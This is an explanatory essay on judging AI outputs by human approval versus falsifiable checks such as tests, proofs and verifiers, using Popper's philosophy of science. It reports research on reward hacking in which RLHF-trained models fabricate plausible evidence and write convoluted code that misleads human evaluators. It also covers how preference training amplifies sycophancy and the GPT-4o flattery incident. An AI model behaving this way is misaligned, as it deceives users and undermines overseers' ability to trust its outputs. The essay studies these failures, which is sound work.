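# Falsifiability and checkable criteria in place of human approval for judging AI outputs

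## Approval by people and checking by rule

Developers of AI systems need to tell good outputs from bad ones, both when they train a system and when they decide whether to rely on it. One way is human approval, in which a person judges the output, or a model trained on such judgments predicts what the person would have said. Another is a check, a procedure fixed in advance that accepts or rejects the output regardless of whether anyone likes it. Examples include answer keys, suites of program tests, machine-verified proofs, and comparisons of forecasts with what later happened. Philosophers of science have long drawn a related distinction between claims that people find convincing and claims that have survived a test they could have failed. Karl Popper argued that a claim is scientific only if it could fail such a test, a property called falsifiability.

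### One request, judged three ways

Suppose somebody asks a language model (a program that produces text, including computer code) to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The model returns a dozen lines of code, which may or may not be correct.

A colleague could read the outputs and approve them. That approval shows that a competent person looked and found nothing wrong. Readers catch many mistakes, and they notice things nobody thought to ask for, such as a needless loop. But even very good readers miss errors in very short programs. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes one in binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range left to search. One line computes the midpoint of two positions by adding them and dividing by two. On lists of roughly a billion entries, the sum can exceed the largest number the variable can hold and wrap round to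 a negative value, which makes the program fail. Bloch had written that line himself for Java's standard library, and it stayed there for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The same error occurs in mergesort, a common sorting method.

The colleague could also run the code. In Software Foundations' *Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook series on program verification, the example test runs the function on the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and checks that it returns the same numbers in order. Passing shows only that the function handles this list. A function that drops repeated numbers would fail because this list has repeats, but it would pass on 3, 1, 2. A function that contains only the stored answer would also pass this test. Testers can rule out more faulty functions by adding awkward inputs, such as an empty list or a list already in order, but no finite set of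 tests can cover the infinitely many possible lists.

A proof can cover all the lists at once, but someone must first write a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. The specification in *Sort* requires that, for every input list, the output is in order and is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same elements the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would count as a sorting algorithm, since an empty list is trivially in order. The chapter then has the reader prove that insertion sort, a simple method, meets both requirements, using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step.

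The proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits. The chapter sets running time aside, and insertion sort takes time that grows with the square of the list's length, so the proved function might be useless to someone with ten million records. The proof also applies only to the program as it describes it, with numbers that have no upper limit, unlike those in most working programs. A similar problem affected the binary search in Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls*. Bentley had proved his version correct and then tested it, but by Bloch's account the overflow error stayed in it for two decades. Bentley had assumed that the midpoint line computes an average, which it does only until the sum gets too large.

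No one can prove that the specification is the right one either. *Sort* acknowledges that the requirement begins as an informal idea, and no formal step leads from that idea to the written specification. The chapter instead builds confidence by defining "in order" twice, once for neighbouring elements and once for any two positions in the list, and proving that the definitions agree. This guards against mistakes in writing the requirement down, but it doesn't help someone who wanted the wrong thing.

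The three verdicts can also differ in working software. Tim Peters wrote the sorting program TimSort for Python in 2002, and it later became the default in Java and Android too. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that it runs on billions of devices. They and their colleagues tried to prove it correct and failed because it had a bug. TimSort divides a list into ordered stretches and records their lengths in a small array. The array is big enough only if the lengths satisfy a certain inequality, but the code enforced that inequality only for the last three stretches, which does not guarantee it for the earlier ones. The team built an input that exploited this gap and crashed TimSort. After changing the code to look at the last four stretches, they were able to prove it correct, which took more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones.

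In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues showed that Java's other sorting routine is correct, but that one annotation in its code, stating a condition that should hold on every pass through a loop, is false. A reader who approved the routine because of that annotation would have reached the right conclusion from a false premise.

### Where the reward comes from

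So far the verdict has come after the fact. Developers also train models on verdicts, and then a mistaken verdict changes the model.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes one round. The training program takes a prompt, such as a request for a sorting function, and has the model, which researchers call the policy, produce several outputs. Each output receives a numerical score, the reward. The program then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make outputs with a high reward more probable and the others less so, and moves on to another prompt. Nobody has to show the model how to sort. This is useful because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a trainer often cannot demonstrate the right path to an answer but can check whether the model has arrived at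 one.

This loop works the same way wherever the number comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, it comes from people at one remove. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. The developers first train a model on about ten thousand examples, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. People then compare outputs written for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer; InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this. Since people cannot read every output that the later training will generate, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each output a score r, and the usual assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, is that only the difference between two scores matters:

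P(output 1 preferred to output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and a lead of two points raises that to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the policy trains against the reward model on a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). This stage normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the policy's starting point, because the scores are only a stand-in for what people want.

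Adding ten to every score leaves all the formula's predicted preferences unchanged. A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural zero, no score at which an output starts to be correct. It can rank one sorting function above another even when both are broken.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of language models. It keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that gives a fixed reward if the output is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. Lambert, who worked on that project, gives two examples. When the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the model may reason however it likes as long as it marks its final answer, which a few lines of code compare with 77. When the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number,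 the verifier runs the function and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for n = 0, 1 and 10. The team had first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, a name that fits the primes problem, which has one true answer, but fits code badly, because infinitely many different programs are correct and a test suite can accept any of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner to the list of what can be checked.

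### What is wanted, what people say, what the reward measures

Much confusion about both methods comes from treating three things as one: the intended criterion, which is what the designer wants the output to satisfy; what human evaluators say about the output; and what the training reward measures. With the sorting function, the designer may want code that sorts customer records quickly on the company's own machines. The evaluators may say they prefer the version with the friendlier explanation. The reward may be a predicted preference or a record that the code passed three tests.

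In RLHF, errors can enter between the intended criterion and the reward in two ways. Evaluators can misjudge the output, and the reward model can mispredict the evaluators. RLVR removes both sources of error because no evaluator judges the individual output, but what the verifier checks can still differ from what the designer wants. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, the intended criterion is itself a choice: if the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer, the verifier should reject a correct answer reached through bad steps.

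A judge or verifier makes a false positive error when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative error when it rejects a correct one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists only one way for RLVR to fail, which is accepting a wrong output. This leaves out false negatives, which are common. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2".

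Gupta and Joshi cite error rates measured on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives. A language model used as the checker had 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives. Those rates give the following counts for a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, half of them correct.

| Verdict | 500 correct answers | 500 wrong answers |
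|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker accepts | 448 | 0 (false positives) |
| Rule-based checker rejects | 52 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Language model accepts | 419 | 168 (false positives) |
| Language model rejects | 81 (false negatives) | 332 |

Of the 587 answers that the language model accepts, 168 (29 percent) are wrong. If the problems were harder, so that only 100 of the 1,000 answers were correct, and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would accept about 84 correct answers and 302 wrong ones. Then 78 percent of the answers that earn the reward would be wrong. So a developer who knows only the judge's error rates can't tell what the policy will learn from, because that also depends on how often the policy is right.

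The same two terms apply to people. Everyone who read Bentley's binary search and judged it correct for lists of any length produced a false positive.

### Proved, tested, falsifiable, approved

People use "approved" and "falsifiable" as if they were interchangeable words of praise for an output. The claim "this function sorts every list" is approved if somebody has accepted it, or if a model predicts that somebody would. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and a single list returned in the wrong order would contradict this one. The claim was falsifiable before anyone ran the function, because falsifiability depends on what a claim says, not on its record. Many falsifiable claims are false. Programmers might approve the claim "this function is elegant", but it is not falsifiable, at least until someone says what would count against it.

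The claim is tested once somebody has made an observation that could have contradicted it, and has passed if the observation did not. It is proved if it follows by valid steps from stated definitions and assumptions. A valid theorem about the function in the textbook is not falsifiable by observation, given the definitions there, but the further claim that the code on somebody's machine behaves like that function is falsifiable, and the crash reported to Bloch contradicted it.

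The claim that TimSort would never crash on a valid list was falsifiable from the start, but it was false until the program was repaired. The maintainers of several major platforms had approved the program, and years of daily use had tested it, before an attempt to prove the claim exposed the error.

Sorting is easy to check by rule because a specification can capture most of what anyone wants from a sort. Lambert gives a harder example. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and then asks which poem is better. That question has no answer key, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. Much ordinary work falls between these cases. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training with graded rewards, describes responses that meet some of a request's requirements and miss others, for which a single right-or-wrong mark is too coarse. For example, if someone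 asks for a sorting function and an explanation that a beginner can follow, tests can check the function, but judging the explanation requires a reader or a criterion that nobody has written yet.

Approval and checking also require different kinds of effort. People have to spend time comparing outputs, and have to do it again when the outputs change too much for the old comparisons to cover them. A test takes little effort to run once it exists, but the proof for TimSort required specialists to do some of the hardest verification work anyone had done on a Java library. Someone also has to choose the tests or write the specification, which takes the kind of human judgment that checking was supposed to make unnecessary. It remains to be settled whether checks can replace approval, for which outputs, and with how much effort once that judgment is included.

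## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

A policy trained on human approval can raise its reward by giving correct outputs more often, or by giving outputs that evaluators more often believe are correct. Earning the reward without meeting the intended criterion is called reward hacking. Many known cases are easy to spot. For example, one early summarizing model scored well on an automatic measure with summaries that people could barely read. A wrong output that the evaluator accepts is more serious, because human review, which usually catches the problem, has failed too.

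### Two tasks with known answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this second kind of failure. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's judgments of an output with whether it was correct. One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

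The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. The team first trained them to imitate human-written arguments or reference programs, and then to score well on a stand-in for human approval. For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two responses to their prompt and pick the better one. For the programs, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two evaluators correlated with each other (0.63).

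Human evaluators then judged the outputs for 250 questions sampled from each dataset. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after its training on approval.

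| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Training hardly changed the correctness of the model's outputs in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Error rates rose for between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Carelessness does not explain it either, since evaluators checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

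The evaluators' comments help explain how this happened. The models invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later evidence included things like a plausible statistic. Arguments also became more consistent after training, whereas earlier ones might defend one option and then choose the other. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to read them and relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

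Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used probes to detect flawed programs almost perfectly in a model they had deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model.

### The same models trained on correctness

In an appendix to the paper, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with correctness as the reward, using the answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the earlier rewards. The reward for the questions did not favour good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators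 to answer that they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

The programming half of the experiment compares thin checks with thorough ones. One run used two easy tests, the other used all of them, and no human verdict entered the reward in either. The experiment shows how a policy behaves when a check is about as demanding as a hurried reviewer, but it supports thorough checks over thin ones more directly than it supports checks over human judgment.

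The question-answering half has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found from the code that the reward model never saw the passage a question was about, and the policy saw only its opening, fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88 percent of cases this opening did not contain enough to settle the answer. With too little text to find the answer and a reward model that could not check it, the policy had little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98 percent of the time.

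They then re-ran the Chatbot Arena setting with the full passages, a newer model that could fit them (Llama 3.1), and prompts that had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original policy had stayed at around 50. To test the effect of the missing text, they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original run, did not fall while the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't improve, but it was not enough on its own to produce the reward hacking, even though Chandna and colleagues at one point attribute the hacking entirely to it. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed.

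However, Wen and colleagues report that correctness did rise when they rewarded it. If the passages in that run were equally short, the policy had something to learn from, and the approval-like rewards failed to make it more correct.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check long articles either. This is a reasonable defence of using a reward model without access to the passage, but a weaker defence of withholding the passage from the policy, which no developer would do by choice. The original paper does not mention that either model lacked the passage.

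The programming result is less in doubt, although about a third of its problem statements were also cut short and programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and they ran no human evaluations. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how much misleading behavior ordinary training produces. The experiment does not reliably measure this. It used 7B models and hurried evaluators, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or expertise would have kept the evaluators from being misled.

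### How a small tilt grows

A policy can exploit its evaluators by agreeing with them, without inventing any evidence. Sycophancy is the habit of endorsing a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on preferences makes sycophancy worse.

Suppose a user asks why insertion sort is faster than mergesort on long lists, which it is not. Before RLHF, the model sometimes goes along with the premise and sometimes corrects it. In the idealized version of RLHF that the paper analyses, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward r:

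new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Now sort the possible responses into those that agree with the false premise and those that correct it. Let p be the share that agreed before training, m₁ the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over the correcting ones. Then:

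change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement with the false premise grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Training only shifts probability among responses that the model could already give, so agreement can grow without any new behaviour.

Even a slight preference among raters can substantially change how often a model agrees with a false premise. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the agreeing response then scores about 0.2 higher. With that preference held fixed, a model that initially agreed 30 percent of the time would agree 34 percent of the time at β = 1, 54 percent at β = 5 and 76 percent at β = 10. A model that initially agreed only 1 percent of the time would reach just 7 percent at β = 10, because p(1 − p) is very small when p, the initial probability of agreeing,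 is close to 0.

When training pressure is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of averages, and agreement grows if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger pressure, a few exceptionally high-scoring responses can determine the result. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −1, and the tenth scores 3. Agreement scores worse on average, and at β = 0.25 the share of responses that agree falls from 30 to about 28 percent. At β = 1 it rises to 50 percent, because training makes the rare response that flatters well much more common. A developer who looked only at average scores would have wrongly predicted a fall at β = 1.

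In this account, the tilt in the reward comes from the raters. It depends on how strongly they favour one side when a pair contains one agreeing and one correcting response. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, cannot create it. Raters may prefer the agreeing response because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they do not test this.

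Researchers tested whether publicly used reward models favor responses that endorse a user's false belief. For each factual question, they added a false belief to the prompt and generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the false belief on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. Optimizing for a learned reward therefore made the model more truthful on most of these questions but less truthful on a large minority.

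The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false premise. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows the premise is false, which is close to requiring a check. They also contrast reward models with rewards from unit tests or proof checkers. If a test or checker rewards wrong outputs, it was badly written and someone can fix it, but a reward model that favours agreement because raters do has correctly learned their preference.

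### Which agreement people reward

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a dataset in which people prefer agreeable responses may just contain many users who are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They had a language model grade three public collections of human comparisons on whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response went along with it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 test items.

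In HH-RLHF, a collection from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, the site's users compared the responses. In Community Alignment, which aims to capture differences in values, annotators from five countries compared them. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

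| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators like agreement. This seems mostly right, since the overall preference is weak, ties are the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference is for agreeing with claims that deserved it. But the largest figure in the table is for Chatbot Arena users whose moral claims were invalid, the case where flattery does the most damage. Those users were judging responses to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture that self-rating is the worst case, but the collections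 differ in too many other ways to establish it.

The two papers also conflict less than their titles suggest. The condition for amplification applies prompt by prompt, so even if people prefer agreement only weakly on average, training could still increase it strongly on particular kinds of question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the comparisons without training a model on them, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. They did train a small model on scores from a language model acting as judge. Telling the judge to value qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony produced about three points more unwarranted agreement than telling it to value the opposite. Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the bias toward agreement if the model's instructions still reflect people's liking for it.

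### How well people know their own choices

Raters' preferences may favour the wrong things, and they may also be less settled than the argument so far has assumed. In psychology experiments on choice blindness, people pick one of two faces, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and most of them then explain why they chose the face they were handed.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the comparisons used in RLHF. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a page presented a response as their choice and asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, that response was actually the one they had rejected. Participants didn't object in 91 percent of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then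 showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment undermines the idea that a developer can confirm a preference by asking for the reason behind it, since people gave equally long and fluent reasons for choices they had not made. The 91 percent figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the responses and the system records the choice the person made. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, or lost track of two unfamiliar texts that they could no longer see side by side. Participants in the same study agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and this may matter more for training than the 91 percent figure.

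Wu then asked whether a developer would notice bad labels. He trained reward models on data in which he had swapped a known share of the labels at random. With 10 percent swapped, the models' accuracy in predicting people's choices, the standard measure of quality, fell by only 0.9 points. The average margin by which the models scored preferred responses above rejected ones shrank much faster. It halved with 16 percent of the labels swapped for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. With 50 percent swapped, the labels contain no information. Using a reward model trained on those labels to choose the best of up to 64 responses brought no real gain, but its scores for the chosen responses kept rising as there were more to choose from, so the responses appeared to be improving. Wu measured the real gain with a reward model trained on the original labels, so his measure of it was also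 based on what people preferred, not on what was correct.

### An update that users liked

A version of this failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

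Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed or dismissed their concern. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague objection and released the model.

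The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

This is better evidence than a laboratory study in that nobody designed the reward to fail. But it is also weaker, because OpenAI offered only an early assessment, with no experiment that removed the thumbs-up signal and kept everything else the same, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed. OpenAI also suspected memory, which it had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect across 14 models. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted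 agreement by 7 points on average, and by as much as 21 points in GPT-4o Mini.

Users who press the thumbs-up button usually decide quickly, and they are rating answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. The testers who felt uneasy also relied on human judgment, but they had more time, more experience and no personal stake in the answer. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when user trials look good, and that it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

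## What falsification demands of a test

GPT-4o could not have failed OpenAI's launch evaluations for flattery, because none of them measured it. Passing a test is evidence for a claim only if it was possible to fail. Popper built a philosophy of science on that idea. Later writers have attacked it, and some have quantified it.

### One counterexample and any number of successes

Popper published *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. Its opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, concerns general claims such as "all swans are white". No number of white swan sightings entails this claim, because the next swan may be black, but a single black swan contradicts it. Popper calls this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying.

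"This function sorts every list" is also a universal claim. If it is true, the function must turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, so we can deduce from any other result that the claim is false. A correct result doesn't prove the claim, because the function could still fail on another list.

The asymmetry holds only for general claims. One short calculation settles whether the sum of the primes below 20 is 77. For claims that something exists, the asymmetry is reversed. A single crash proves the claim "some list crashes this program", but no finite number of clean runs refutes it. A developer can settle whether each of a model's answers is correct by checking it against a key, but usually wants to know whether the model can solve problems of that kind, which is a general claim.

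Popper used the asymmetry to decide which statements belong to empirical science. "It will rain here tomorrow" belongs because a dry day would contradict it, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. A theory's potential falsifiers, as Popper (1959) calls them in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, are the conceivable reports of events that would contradict it. A theory with more potential falsifiers gives us more information about the world. For example, the textbook's two-part specification of sorting has more of them than "the output is in order" alone.

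In his lecture *Science* (1957), Popper recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour. It could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it by his need to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child by his need to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue.

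Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars close to the sun would appear shifted away from it by a definite amount. Astronomers photographed them during the 1919 eclipse, and if the shift had been absent, the theory would have failed. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. He added in a footnote that older physics, given a certain assumption about light, could account for about half of the shift, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence.

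A chatbot's advice can resemble Adler's diagnosis. Suppose somebody asks whether to leave a job, and the model tells them to weigh their options honestly and do what matters most to them. If things go well, the advice was wise, and if they go badly, the person did not weigh the options honestly, so no outcome could count against the claim that the advice was wise. The claim would become testable if somebody said beforehand what would count against it, for instance that most people who followed the advice regretted their decision a year later. Popper insists on setting this condition beforehand because otherwise people can interpret any outcome as a success. He objected that Freud and Adler cited clinical observations as evidence for theories that no observation could have contradicted, but he believed they had noticed important things, and he did not think that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless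 or worthless.

Popper calls a claim corroborated if it has survived serious attempts to refute it. Corroboration describes the claim's record so far and does not make it true, or even probable. Inferring probability from past successes requires a general principle connecting the two. That principle would itself need justification from experience, which would require another principle, and so on without end.

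However, Popper never explains in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* how far anyone can rely on the predictions of a well-corroborated theory, as Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) point out in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*. A company deciding whether to use a program that has passed its tests needs to know how far it can rely on the program's later outputs.

### When the test is at fault

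The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and on other theories. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these other premises is false, but logic alone can't determine which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, claiming that people can keep believing any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

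Software tests can have this problem too. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) used HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, one of which had a faulty test. The correct answer was a single number, but the test tried to unpack it as if it held several, so a correct program would have failed. İşcan excluded the problem from the part of the study where this occurred. The study also checked the tests separately from the programs being evaluated, by first running them on known correct solutions and stopping if any solution failed.

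Popper accepts Duhem's logical point and writes that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, since a defender can always call the results unreliable or add an assumption that explains them away. He answers that scientists should agree not to rescue theories in this way. They may add an assumption only if it makes the theory more open to refutation. They should also treat a theory as refuted only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, because a few stray observations may be mistakes.

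Suppose a sorting function returns a wrong list. Its author could call this list an exception, which protects the function and predicts nothing new. Or the author could blame a faulty memory chip, which predicts that the function will sort the same list correctly on another machine and that other programs will misbehave on this one. Popper's rule allows the second excuse because its predictions can be checked. An automatic verifier cannot apply this rule, so it rejects any output that fails the test, even if the test is at fault.

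Thomas Kuhn objected to falsification on historical grounds in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists routinely keep theories that conflict with some observations, because rejecting a theory at every conflict would leave them with none. They treat most conflicts as puzzles to solve within the theory.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, tried to distinguish reasonable persistence with a theory from stubbornness. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers in the 1840s kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated its position and found Neptune there. They later tried the same approach with Mercury, but the planet they proposed did not exist, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the orbit. For Lakatos, patching a theory is reasonable as long as the patches lead to new predictions, some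 of which come true, and don't only explain failures after they happen. This extends Popper's rule about added assumptions to a whole series of theories. But Lakatos set no deadline, so a defender can always say that the successful prediction is still to come.

Refuting a claim about an output does not settle what to do with the output. An input that crashed TimSort refuted the claim that the program never fails, but repairing the program made more sense than discarding it. This supports Kuhn and Lakatos's point that scientists can reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction.

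### How likely the test was to expose the fault

Popper asked for severe tests. According to İşcan, the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos define a claim as passing a test severely when the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false.

To put a number on this, someone has to specify how the claim might be false. Suppose a sorting program is wrong on 2 percent of inputs, and a tester draws inputs at random from the same population. Each test misses the fault with probability 0.98, and n independent tests all miss it with probability 0.98^n. Then:

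probability that at least one test exposes the fault = 1 − 0.98^n

For a program that is wrong on only 0.1 percent of inputs, 0.999 replaces 0.98.

| Random tests | Chance of exposing a 2% fault | Chance of exposing a 0.1% fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 228 | 99% | 20% |
| 4,603 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A program that passes 228 tests has therefore passed a severe test of the claim that it is wrong on less than 2 percent of inputs like those tested, but not of the claim that it sorts every list. The restriction to similar inputs matters because no number of random tests on lists of a few hundred numbers could have exposed the overflow error in binary search.

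Larger test suites do expose real errors. HumanEval+ averages 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original HumanEval. İşcan cites its developers' finding that the larger suite lowered the measured success rates of 26 language models by up to 28.9 percent. Many of the programs that the original tests accepted were wrong.

The severity of a test does not by itself determine how likely a passing program is to be correct. As with the judges' error rates earlier, that also depends on how many programs were wrong to begin with. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs have the 2 percent fault and the other 100 are correct. After 10 tests, about 735 faulty programs and all 100 correct ones remain, so 88 percent of the survivors are faulty. After 228 tests, about 9 faulty programs remain, or 8 percent of the survivors, even though the tests together had a 99 percent chance of exposing each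 one.

*The big test of corroboration* (2008) raises the puzzle that the severest test of any hypothesis would be to carry out every possible test. This is feasible for some programs, such as a function that sorts three digits. It has only 1,000 possible inputs, and running it on all of them settles whether it works on the machine used. But running every test amounts to verification, which Popper thought impossible for the laws of science because they cover unlimited cases, as does the claim that a program sorts every list.

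### Tests that have already shaped the program

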